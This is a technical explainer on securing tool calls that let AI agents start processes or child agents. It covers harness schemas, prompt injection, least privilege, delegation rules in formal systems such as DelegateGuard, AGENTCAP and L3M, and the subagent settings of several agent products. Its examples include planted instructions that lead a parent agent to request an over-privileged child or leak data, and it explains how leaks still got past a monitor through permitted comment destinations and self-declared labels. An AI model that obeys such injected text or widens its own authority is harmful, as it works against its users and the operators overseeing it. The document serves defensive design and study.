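# Security boundaries for tool calls that start processes or child agents

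## How a model's tool call starts a process or a child agent

A large language model only produces text. An AI agent combines the model with software, called the harness, that turns some of the text into actions, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a program. To trigger an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. The harness reads the request and carries it out. A spawn call is a tool call that starts either a process, which is a running program with its own memory, or a second agent that takes over part of the job. The agent that makes the call is the parent agent, and the one it creates is the child agent, or "subagent" in many products.

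Coding agents often make spawn calls. An agent fixing a bug may run the project's tests as a process and have a child agent search several thousand files, so that the search results do not fill up the text the parent works from. Before it can start, the process or child needs an instruction, a folder to work in and a set of tools. It may also need a key for an online service and a sandbox, which is a limit on what it can reach, enforced by the operating system or a container. The model can write some of these settings into the call itself. Which ones it can write matters a great deal, because hostile text can mislead the model.

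### One spawn call from start to finish

The developer first writes a schema that lists the tool's name, purpose and fields, and the type of value each field accepts. The harness sends the schema to the model with the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application then receives a tool call from the model, runs code with the call's input, sends the output back, and gets either a final answer or more calls. The model can act only through these calls, and Anthropic's page for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, says that it "never runs anything on its own".

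Suppose a harness offers an invented tool, `start_worker`, and the model fills it in like this, in JSON, a plain-text format for named values:

```json
{
  "goal": "Find out why the date parser fails its tests",
  "context": "The failures began after Tuesday's library upgrade",
  "agent_type": "investigator",
  "model": "fast",
  "tools": ["read_file", "run_shell"],
  "working_directory": "/home/ana/calendar",
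  "sandbox": "project-only",
  "command": "pytest tests/dates",
  "environment": {"TZ": "UTC"},
  "credentials": "ana-staging"
}
```

The harness parses this text and usually checks it against the schema. Without further measures, the model follows the schema only because it learned to in training, and it sometimes fails to. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, that added made-up fields to calls to the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 made this mistake about 20% of the time. No attacker was involved, and the required fields were correct in the calls he inspected. Pi rejects such calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, silently drops the unknown fields, according to Ronacher's reading of its compressed source code. A stray field in an editing tool does little harm, but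 if a harness passed the whole object to the code that launches processes, the model could set options that the schema never offered.

OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a strict mode against this. It restricts the model's output, piece by piece, to text that fits the schema, so the tool's name and input are always valid, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. When Ronacher turned it on, his invented fields disappeared. But strict mode guarantees only the form of a call. As *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) points out, a schema can rule out a malformed account number in a payment, but it can't be used to tell whether a well-formed one belongs to an attacker. Similarly, "project-only" and "none" might both be legal values of `sandbox` in the invented call. Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph,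 LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the values in a call against a policy by default before running it.

After parsing the call, the harness combines it with trusted configuration and the parent's settings. Trusted configuration is any settings the operator or user has stored where model output cannot change them. The harness may also pass some of the parent's settings to the child, which is called inheritance. The combined result is the effective settings, which the child runs with. The simplest method takes each value from the call if the model supplied one, otherwise from the parent, otherwise from the configured default. Under this method, an operator who sets the default sandbox to "read-only" does not prevent the model from choosing a less restrictive one, because the default applies only when the model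 leaves the field empty.

Then the harness starts the process or the child. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) defines a new child agent by its role, its capabilities (for instance, whether it may create or stop other agents), its lifespan and its memory mode, which determines whether it receives all of the parent's memory, a selected part or none. In this model, the role also determines which tools and services the child may use. The child then runs its own loop of model output and tool calls. When it finishes, the harness returns its answer to the parent as the result of the spawn call, and the parent reads that answer like any other text. Some harnesses make the parent wait for the child, but many let the parent continue while the child works.

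### Three kinds of field

The model wrote every value in the call above, so every field is model-controlled, but the fields do not all carry the same risk. `goal` and `context` are task content. A bad value in either leads to wasted or wrong work and may well pass a hostile instruction to the child, but it does not by itself expand what the child can access.

`agent_type` lets the model choose among agent types the operator has defined. For example, the operator might define an investigator that can read files and a tester that can also run them. Through this choice, the model can get no more access than the most powerful of these types allows.

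The remaining fields, except perhaps `model`, are authority-bearing, meaning that their values change what the new process or agent may do. `tools` and `sandbox` do this explicitly. `command` determines which program runs. `environment` can hold harmless settings such as the time zone, but programs also use environment variables to find other programs and load libraries, so free control over the environment can amount to control over the command. `credentials` determines the identity the child uses with other services. `working_directory` can matter as much as `sandbox` if the sandbox permits writing "inside the working directory", because it then determines where the child can write.

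That last case depends on how the sandbox rule is worded, and a field's kind often depends on something outside the field. In a harness that supports several companies' models, `model` may select not only a fast or slow option but also the provider, the address that receives the user's files, and the key billed for the call. `agent_type` is no longer a safe menu if the agent can write to the folder that holds the type definitions. Even `goal` becomes a command if the harness pastes it unescaped into a line that a shell will interpret. The field names stay the same in all these cases, so a reviewer who looks only at the schema will miss the change.

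Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a classic case of such a change. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, users could run a compiler and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff gave it permission to write in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. A user who had come across the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy insists that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct until somebody granted the extra permission. To notice the problem in time, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

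A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. In Hardy's example, a compiler had authority from both the user and the company, Tymshare, but couldn't specify which authority it meant to use for each file. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that a user could pass the compiler only files the user was already entitled to write. A spawn call has the same weakness as the original compiler, because the model supplies the name of a program, folder or set of credentials, and the harness uses its own authority to act on that name.

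### Why the harness cannot trust what the model writes

At Tymshare the user typed the file name, but with an agent the dangerous value can come from someone who never uses the system. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and the model follows as if it were an instruction. The text may be in a web page, an email, a source code comment or the output of another tool. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one stream. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the unit of text that a model predicts. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests that designers regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

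A tool call can therefore be harmful even when the user is honest. Ana may ask only for a fix to a date parser, but an attacker may have written the library's changelog, which the agent reads while working on the fix. The model doesn't have to be malicious either, because it can cause harm by mistaking a sentence in the changelog for an instruction.

How often a model attempts an attacker's tool call depends heavily on the model and the attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models on ordinary office and industrial tasks with hostile text planted in the material. The models proposed the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of the attack episodes. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the cheaper ones, which companies use for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on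 average, and the flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These figures count attempts under test conditions, and neither study looked specifically at spawn calls. Recorded incidents outside tests are still fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, although the security foundation OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks in August 2026 for the third time running.

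Aljumaily and colleagues tested a warning telling models to ignore instructions in the text they read. It lowered the rate at which one model obeyed the attacker from 86% to 55%, and the other model's rate from 67% to 65%. Marking the untrusted text and adding a second model as a detector cut the rates to 0% and 12%, but these attacks did not adapt to the defence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews such methods and concludes that they reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. A check in ordinary code does not depend on the model's resistance in the same way. When Aljumaily and colleagues let the two models propose any call and checked each one against what the task allowed, attacks succeeded in 1.3% and 7.7% of the episodes.

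A harness should therefore treat a spawn call as untrusted input, the way a web server treats a form submitted by a stranger. Most calls will be safe, but the harness cannot identify the unsafe ones by their sender.

### Least privilege, and who decides what is least

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the harm that an accident or error can do. If someone misuses a privilege, there are also fewer programs to investigate. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the risks of agent systems, applies the rule as an upper limit on the tools agents can use and the actions they can take, and adds that the permissions should adapt to the user's request.

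Least privilege is hard to apply to spawn calls because the privileges a child needs depend on its job, which the parent model has only just made up. The operator who wrote the configuration last month could not know that today's child would need only to read one folder. This is a reason to put `tools` and `sandbox` in the schema, since a model that can ask for less than the default brings the child closer to least privilege. But the model can also use the same fields to ask for more. The usual solution is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may stay equal or shrink, but never grow.

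Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why it is hard to tell who has access in a system where programs can grant it. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can read a file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, can change the rule about access, or can change who may change that rule. Likewise, an agent that has no network access but can start a child with network access effectively has that access too.

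The difficulty does not arise for fields whose correct value the application already knows. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in such arguments. If the order number is known, for example, the refund tool should have no field for it, and code should supply it. OpenAI offers this as a way to make calls more reliable, but it is also good security advice. It would remove `credentials` and probably `working_directory` from the invented call.

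### What the operating system separates, and what it does not

When the harness starts a process, the operating system applies its own inheritance rules. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a process starts another program by copying itself, and the copy then replaces its code with the new program's. The new program normally receives the parent's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. It also keeps files and network connections that the parent had open, unless the parent marked them for closing. Apart from a few specially marked programs that switch identity, it runs as the same user, so it can open whatever that user can open. Windows also passes on the environment and the user's identity by default, but passes on open files only if the parent enables this.

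If a Linux process has restricted itself with seccomp, which filters requests to the operating system's kernel, or with Landlock, which can confine it to certain files, every process it starts also inherits that restriction and cannot lift it. A harness that launches a command inside a sandbox can therefore leave enforcement to the operating system, even for programs that command starts, but the harness must still remove the keys from the environment.

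A child agent often gets none of this, because it is often not a process. Many harnesses run a child as a thread, a second line of execution inside the same program, or as another task in the harness's queue. Threads share memory, open files, environment and, in practice, user identity. Linux can apply some restrictions to a single thread, but they provide little separation when the thread can alter memory that unrestricted threads will use. The child's model does not execute anything itself. The harness carries out the child's tool calls with its own authority, as it does for the parent. The child's list of tools and its permission mode (the setting that decides which calls run at once, which need approval and which the harness refuses) are stored in the harness's memory and apply only where the harness's code checks them. If the code omits a check, the operating system will not block the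 call, because the call comes from a single program acting within its user's permissions. When such a child runs a shell command, the new process inherits from the harness, and any sandbox around it is one that the harness applied.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

From here on, the attacker controls some of the text that an agent reads, but not the harness's code or the trusted configuration. Mellafe Zuvic writes, "The adversary controls content, not code." *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the same assumption more fully. The untrusted text includes retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, email, stored memory and the earlier outputs of other agents, so a child's answer to its parent is untrusted. The attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep adjusting the text until an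 attack succeeds. The user's typed request counts as trustworthy, though this can be wrong.

Cai and colleagues start one step later, with an agent that an attacker has already taken over through its text, and study how far the damage can spread. They assume that users are honest but cannot inspect every intermediate message, and that the host computer is not compromised. From either starting point, any field in a spawn call that reaches the harness may hold the value an attacker would choose.

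The assumption about trusted configuration takes some work to satisfy because Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage, including when someone first writes it. A settings file in a project folder that the agent can edit doesn't meet this requirement, regardless of what the product's documentation calls it.

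## What formal models require when one agent creates another

To enforce attenuation, a harness needs a definition of authority precise enough for a program to check whether one set of permissions lies within another. Several research groups published such definitions in 2026, many with proofs. They largely agree on the attenuation rule, although *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources and not yet a settled consensus.

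### Comparing two grants

A grant records what an agent may do along several dimensions, such as the tools it may use, the data it may carry and the time its permission ends. A child's grant attenuates its parent's if it is no wider on any dimension. A child cannot, for example, trade shell access for network access that its parent lacks.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, state the rule in five lines. Their system, published in October, is a reference monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks every action before it happens. A DelegateGuard grant names a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the sinks (destinations) it may send data to, and a depth, which limits how many further levels of delegation may follow. The monitor creates a child grant only if every line holds:

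```
purpose(child)     equals purpose(parent) or is a part of it
labels(child)      ⊆  labels(parent)
operations(child)  ⊆  operations(parent)
sinks(child)       ⊆  sinks(parent)
depth(child)       <  depth(parent)
```

The sign ⊆ means "is a subset of", so everything in the child's set must also be in the parent's.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent may read, transform and transmit the confidential clauses, and it may delegate. It may send data to two sinks, the reply to the user and an internal destination. It creates a child to format the summary and gives it only the "transform" and "transmit" operations and one sink, the reply to the user. The contract contains a planted clause telling the agents to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the misled parent requests a child whose sinks include that address,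 the monitor refuses the request before the child is created, because the address is not among the parent's own sinks.

If a grandchild's grant lies within the child's, and the child's lies within the parent's, then the grandchild's also lies within the parent's. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, use this to prove that no sequence of delegations permits an effect outside the root grant, the one from which all the others descend. Their grants also contain obligations, such as a review that someone must approve before the agent acts. A child may have fewer permissions than its parent, but it must keep all of the parent's obligations and may receive additional ones. The same goes for prohibitions. A harness that combined two lists of forbidden actions by keeping only the entries they share would widen the child's authority.

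*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) uses a stricter comparison. An agent holds a signed token for each kind of action on each resource, such as writing to a bank account's transfers. Each token also names the agent, the session and a declared intent, and has an expiry time and a call limit. When a parent delegates a token, the action and resource must stay exactly the same, the expiry time may not be later, the call limit may not be higher, and the delegation depth must fall. A child therefore has less authority than its parent mainly because it receives fewer tokens. The delegating agent signs each step. Before a call goes through, a gateway checks the chain from the child's token back to one that the policy engine issued, and a single revoked link invalidates the chain.

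Attenuation is a weaker requirement than least privilege. Under DelegateGuard's rule, a child may have all of its parent's operations, data and sinks as long as its depth is lower, so least privilege still depends on somebody choosing a smaller set. The rule also doesn't limit which of the parent's text the child reads. Cai and colleagues propose a separate invariant for that.

### Budgets and depth

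Two children can both have permission to read a file without using it up, but a budget runs out as they spend it. AGENTCAP's rule compares each child with its parent separately, so by that rule alone a parent with a budget of 100 calls could create two children with 100 calls each. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that may each make one purchase, and so can make two between them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) makes the same point about children that run at the same time, and has the system reserve each child's share of the budget when the parent creates that child.

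The Agent Operating System, a proposed architecture that Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, describe without measurements, states the rule for budgets as a sum:

```
budget(child 1) + ... + budget(child n)  ≤  remaining budget(parent)
```

The accounting must also be atomic, meaning that the harness checks and reserves an amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise the harness could check two simultaneous requests for 60 against the same available 100 and approve both.

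*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) treats the budget as a loan. L3M is a harness from Amazon written in Lean, a programming language that also lets developers prove statements about their code. Its budget, called fuel, is a number of model calls. A parent lends fuel to each child, and the harness refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent.

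All this requires a shared record of what each agent has reserved. Some systems use signed tokens that an agent can narrow for a child without contacting the issuer. This works for restricting tools and expiry times, but a token cannot show what the other children have spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this gap in the Agent Identity Protocol, whose tokens carry a limit in dollars. The limit shrinks along a chain of delegations, but it applies to each token separately, so the surrounding software has to track total spending.

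A depth limit restricts the length of a chain but not the number of agents. If a parent with depth 2 creates ten children and each creates ten more, the parent has 110 descendants. A shared budget would limit that number if every child had to receive at least one unit. In L3M, the right to create children is a dimension of the grant, with three levels: no children, children that the harness retires when the call that started them returns, and children that persist.

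### Refusing a request or intersecting it

Suppose Ana's coding agent has the tools read, edit and shell, a budget of 100 and a depth of 2. It requests a child agent to fix the date parser, with the tools read and edit and a budget of 40. Both tools are in the parent's set, and 40 is less than 100, so the harness creates the child with a depth of 1. The parent has a budget of 60 left.

The parent then asks for a second child with read and web and a budget of 70, to look up the library's release notes. This request is too wide because the parent does not hold web and has only 60 left in its budget. A harness that compared each child's budget only with the parent's original 100 would miss the budget problem and hand out 110 in total.

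The harness could refuse the request, or it could silently intersect it with what the parent has:

| | Refuse | Silently intersect |
|---|---|---|
| Second child's tools | No child starts | read |
| Second child's budget | None | 60 |
| Parent's remaining budget | 60 | 0 |
| What the parent is told | It lacks web, and 70 exceeds 60 | Nothing |

Refusal and silent intersection both satisfy attenuation, so neither gives an attacker more authority. After a refusal, the parent can ask for a child with less authority, do the job another way or ask Ana for web access. When a child needs more authority than its parent has, Sharma and Shah require a new grant like Ana's, from someone independent of the parent. After a silent intersection, the second child starts without the tool its job depends on. It may spend its 60 calls searching the project folder and report that it found no relevant release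 notes, and the parent may believe it. The parent also has no budget left to try again.

A refusal also leaves a clearer trace for the operator. An unexpected request for web access may be the first sign that hostile text has misled the parent. AGENTCAP treats denied tool calls as warning signs and lowers an agent's trust score after each one. By default, an agent loses its write permissions after two consecutive denials or other anomalies and all its permissions after three. This could also lock out an agent that is error-prone but not compromised.

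L3M refuses any widening request, which its paper says is "never clamped". AGENTCAP treats such a request as malformed. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) does use intersection. At each step, software outside the model computes the child's scope as the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope defined for its role, but neither scope is a request from the model. Intersection is a reasonable way to combine two trusted limits, but it is misleading when one side is a request and nobody learns that part of it was dropped.

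### Taking authority back

A user who cancels a task expects its child agents to stop too. In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant descended from it, and the monitor checks all of a grant's ancestors before each action. The paper's reason is that many frameworks queue work, so a child may run after the user has cancelled its parent's task. L3M retires an agent's descendants along with it, deepest first, and deletes their grants so that nothing can run under those names again.

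Both designs assume that whoever checks an action can see the current state. Sharma and Shah consider a child on another machine that has lost its connection. Its grant must expire no later than its parent's, but until then the child may keep working without learning of a revocation. They want each delegation record to state the longest acceptable delay in revocation, and they recommend short-lived grants and a live check for high-risk actions.

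*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a branch of the tree does not by itself deal with operations the system has already admitted. The system has to let them finish, block their effects or attach them to another grant that is still valid. Wei and Xiong note that revoking access to information does not recall what the agent has already released.

### What L3M's theorems cover

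L3M's theorems are about the checks in the code that runs, so a change that breaks a proved property does not compile. When a parent asks for a child, the harness reads the parent's grant from a ledger that the parent cannot rewrite. Two of the theorems show that if the harness admits the request, the child's recorded grant lies within the parent's, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

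The model was also meant to limit grants across the whole tree. The obvious limit, that every descendant's stored grant lies within the root's, fails even for the root's own children, and the code includes a counterexample. L3M keeps its agents' work and records in Git, a version-control system, where every agent has branches under its own name. An agent's identity gives it access to these branches, so its stored grant does not list them. When the root shares its branches with a child, the child's grant must list them because the child has a different name. The child's stored grant then contains branches that the root's does not, even though the root shared only access it already had.

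A descendant's grant provably lies within the root's grant plus the branches and mail permissions that each ancestor has under its own name. Any harness that compares written lists of grants could get the wrong answer if a parent has some of its access implicitly, through its identity or its working folder.

The tree theorem allows a descendant to have more than its immediate parent has, though not more than the extended root grant. This can happen because an agent's grant can change after the agent starts, and the harness checks the new grant against its issuer, which may be the agent's grandparent. The theorem also does not apply once a human issues a new grant within the tree, because there is no upper limit on what the human can grant.

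The budget theorem is narrower, covering only one batch of loans. It shows that the children's limits plus what the parent has left do not exceed the parent's original limit. Extending it to a whole run would require a further proof about later loans and returns. Eisenach and colleagues say that they have no safety theorem for a whole session, and that they have argued, but not proved, that the individual checks work together.

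### What the experiments measured

Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacks, one for each combination of five office workflows, three places to plant hostile text and three aims: sending data to a forbidden destination, creating a child with too much authority, and acting after revocation. The monitor blocked all 45 and allowed the 45 matching legitimate actions. As they acknowledge, any correct implementation of the rule would do this, because each attack breaks the rule openly. The test is more informative about the models, since two small open ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases respectively.

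In a longer test, agents based on the Qwen model exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 45 legitimate tasks still succeeded. All 9 leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the permitted destination was a comment that outsiders could read.

The authors then wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agent had. DelegateGuard and a simple fixed list of allowed destinations let the same three succeed. In a separate set of ten cases, a child acted after its authority was revoked or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list permitted them all. In these tests, DelegateGuard's added complexity helped against both of those problems, but the much simpler list was just as good at keeping data away from forbidden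 destinations.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. They ran each configuration once.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
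| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

Without an attack, the agents' task completion rates were 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points lower with AGENTCAP than without it. The policies were written from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks and frozen before testing. An operator who doesn't know users' tasks in advance would find it harder to write policies that fit so well.

These figures are weak evidence about delegation, because both benchmarks test attacks on a single agent. Much of the protection probably comes from another part of AGENTCAP, which checks where sensitive values came from. For example, if a payment's recipient appears only in an untrusted document, AGENTCAP blocks the payment. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller constructed scenarios, in which the system rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Checking a chain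 of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, which is fast enough for practical use.

On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, agents running Claude Opus 5 in L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when they had a shell and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. Removing the shell therefore reduced successes by about a third, which helps explain why operators are reluctant to do it. The same model solved 59.5% in Claude Code with permission checks off, but the L3M paper attributes at least part of that gap to L3M's lack of tuning.

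### Checking every route, and deciding what is narrower

The proofs assume that every action passes through the check. DelegateGuard controls only the events that reach its monitor, and the paper says that a deployment must also stop children from opening network connections directly. The assumption is hardest to satisfy when a child runs inside the harness's own process, where the operating system provides no second check.

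L3M goes furthest towards enforcing it. Any operation that touches files, the network or another program requires a token as an input, and only one module can create each kind of token. The build rejects code that forges a token or bypasses the system. L3M still relies on a good deal of trusted code, including the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and the small pieces of code that make the system calls.

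A harness must also be able to decide whether one grant is narrower than another, a relation Sharma and Shah call "semantic". Permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, but a program can determine this only if someone has defined how the two compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation as a kind of contract, likewise concludes that each field of use needs its own ordering. AGENTCAP mostly avoids this comparison by requiring the action and resource to be identical.

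The subset test compares lists of tools correctly, but it misjudges what agents can do when one tool provides the abilities of another. In the example above, the harness refused the second child because the parent did not hold web. But if the parent's shell can reach the network, the parent can already download a page with a command. A child with read and shell appears narrower than its parent because it lacks edit, yet it can change any file that its shell can write to. Even "edit files" combined with "run the tests" comes close to full shell access, since the child can put any code in a test.

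Inspecting the commands does not solve this in general, because no program can determine what every other program will do. Wei and Xiong propose comparing effects instead of tool names. Each call would have a contract listing everything it might cause, and the harness would allow the call only if the whole list fits within the grant. An accurate list for an unrestricted shell would include almost everything the user can do, so few grants would permit it. For outside services, someone has to compile the list from descriptions and observed behaviour, and Wei and Xiong warn that a wrong contract "breaks soundness silently". L3M runs its ordinary shell in a sandbox without network access. Agents with a special grant can use an unsandboxed shell, but the L3M paper excludes that shell from its argument about confinement.

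Purposes written in free text are no easier to compare. DelegateGuard writes purposes as paths, so `contract.summarize/format` counts as part of `contract.summarize` because the first string begins with the second. This makes the comparison simple but does not establish that the child is formatting anything. AGENTCAP has the model choose an intent from a fixed list, but does not treat that choice as evidence of what the model is doing. Both systems rely mainly on limits on actions and destinations to restrict agents.

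### Misuse of authority a child rightly holds

Attenuation also preserves any mistake in the root grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by leaving the monitor unchanged and adding one outside web address to the root grant, as an operator might for convenience. Of the 45 attacks the monitor had blocked, 30 then succeeded.

A child can misuse its permissions even when the root grant is good, as the nine leaks through code-review comments show. The DelegateGuard paper proves that any monitor that checks the actor, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but not the content, is open to such leaks. If it allows a harmless message to a destination that an attacker can read, it must also allow a secret sent with the same details. The labels might have helped if trusted software had attached them to the data, as DelegateGuard's design requires. In the test, the monitor relied on labels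 that the child declared itself, and a compromised child could leave them out. A monitor that instead blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. A child allowed to read confidential files and send email can email those files to an outsider without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden pairs of actions and checks each new action against everything the session has already done. On 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, in which the test itself supplied the attacker's action, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero. Removing one pair from the list raised the success rate to 39.9%. In another 510 cases, in which the attacker aimed to cause direct harm, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded because each needed only one action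 of a permitted type.

Delegation can reduce the danger if an operator divides the authority sensibly. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent that has network access but cannot read the source code. If the private agent sends the researcher a question with a fixed length of *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits of information about the source code can leave, however much the researcher later sends out. This holds only if the two agents share no other channel, such as files or the timing and number of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

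The same idea can protect an agent from hostile text. A program gives an untrusted web page to a new child that has no access to the parent's files or the network, and the program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the child's answer. An attacker who takes over the child through the page gains almost nothing and can pass at most about 1.6 bits to the parent, but can still make the answer wrong.

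## Which launch settings current agent systems let the model choose

The systems in the previous section check a model's requests. Products in everyday use also restrict which settings the model can request, either by leaving a setting out of the spawn call or by offering a short list of values. These restrictions vary widely. In one product, the model mostly picks a ready-made type of child agent, while in another it can apparently choose the child's tools and turn off the child's permission checks.

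The four products covered here differ in which launch settings they let the model choose. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are assistants that people run themselves and can reach through chat services, and PraisonAI is a Python toolkit for building agents. The documentation used here dates from November 2026 for Claude Code, October for Hermes Agent, and May for OpenClaw and PraisonAI, so the last two may have changed since.

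### Choosing a type of child agent

In Claude Code the spawn call is a tool named `Agent`. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the model writes the child's task and names a type in the field `subagent_type`. Apart from a few built-in types, each type has a definition file, which a person can write by hand. For Ana's date parser it might look like this:

```
---
name: date-investigator
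description: Finds out why date tests fail
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
permissionMode: plan
maxTurns: 20
---
You investigate failing tests and report the cause.
```

Only the name and description are required. The file can also specify MCP servers, a separate copy of the repository, and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. If the model omits `subagent_type`, Claude Code uses the built-in `general-purpose` type, which is one of the least restricted because it has every tool that children can have.

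An operator can remove a type by adding a rule such as `Agent(Explore)` to the list of denied tools in the settings, or deny `Agent` itself to stop the model from creating any children with it. An operator can also use an allowlist. If the agent that runs the main session has `Agent(worker, researcher)` among its tools, it sees only those two types, and a request for any other fails. In the definition of a child that may create its own children, Claude Code ignores the names in the brackets, so the same line restricts nothing there, and nothing in the line indicates this. A deny rule is the better choice for types that no agent should create.

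OpenClaw's equivalent field is `agentId`, which names one of the agents in the operator's configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, an agent can by default create children only under its own identity. The operator can permit other agents by adding their names to `allowAgents`, or permit all of them with an asterisk. OpenClaw looks up a child's login details by agent name, so this list also determines whose credentials the model can use. If the operator turns on `requireAgentId`, OpenClaw refuses calls that leave `agentId` empty, which would otherwise create a child under the parent's identity.

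PraisonAI has a similar list, `allowed_agents`, which is empty by default. In the example in its *Subagent Tool* documentation, an operator allows `explorer` and `reviewer`, and a request for `coder` returns an error. The call has a separate field for the child's tools, and the documentation describes no link between that field and the list. A list that permits only `explorer` therefore may not prevent the model from launching an explorer with a shell. An agent type limits a child's access only if the harness ties the type's name to a set of permissions.

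Hermes has no such types in its standard setup. Its spawn tool, `delegate_task`, has a `role` field that the model can set to `leaf` or `orchestrator`, and only an orchestrator can create further children, according to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*. The operator's depth limit is 1 by default, which makes every child a leaf whichever role the model chooses. The operator can also disable orchestrators. Optional plugins let the model choose among models or user profiles that the operator has named.

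### Choosing tools, permissions and a sandbox

PraisonAI's spawn function gives its caller the most freedom of the four. Each call can set `tools`, `llm` (the language model) and `permission_mode`. The modes range from `plan`, which allows only exploration, to `bypass_permissions`, which skips all checks. The documentation shows these settings as Python arguments and omits the schema that the model receives, but it presents the function as a tool for agents to call, so the model probably sets them. An operator can set `default_permission_mode` to `plan`, but PraisonAI describes the value in the call as an "override", so a call can still choose a more permissive mode.

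OpenClaw's `sessions_spawn` has no field for choosing the child's tools, which the operator's configuration sets. Its sandbox field accepts either `inherit`, the default, or `require`, which makes OpenClaw refuse the call unless the child will run in a sandbox. Neither value turns a sandbox off, and OpenClaw also refuses to let a sandboxed agent start a child that would run without one. The model can therefore ask for more confinement but not less. With only these two values allowed, the harness doesn't need a way to determine which of two grants is narrower.

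OpenClaw also lets the model set `context` and `runtime`. `context` can be `isolated`, which starts the child with a clean record, or `fork`, which gives it the parent's whole conversation. Because the model can also freely choose the child's `model`, a fork could send that conversation to another company's service if the operator has configured one. `runtime` decides whether the child is an ordinary OpenClaw agent or an outside program such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, which OpenClaw runs through ACP (the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for running and communicating with a coding agent from another program). An outside program has its own tools and permission system. OpenClaw hides this option from the model unless the operator has enabled ACP and loaded a plugin for it, and always hides it from sandboxed agents.

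Claude Code reads a child agent's tools and permission mode from its definition file. If the file has no `tools` line, the child inherits every tool available to children. Claude Code ignores any setting it does not recognise and reports no error in the session, so a person who writes `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools` creates a child that still has the tools they meant to remove. Since version 2.1.296, Claude Code has recorded unrecognised settings in its debug log.

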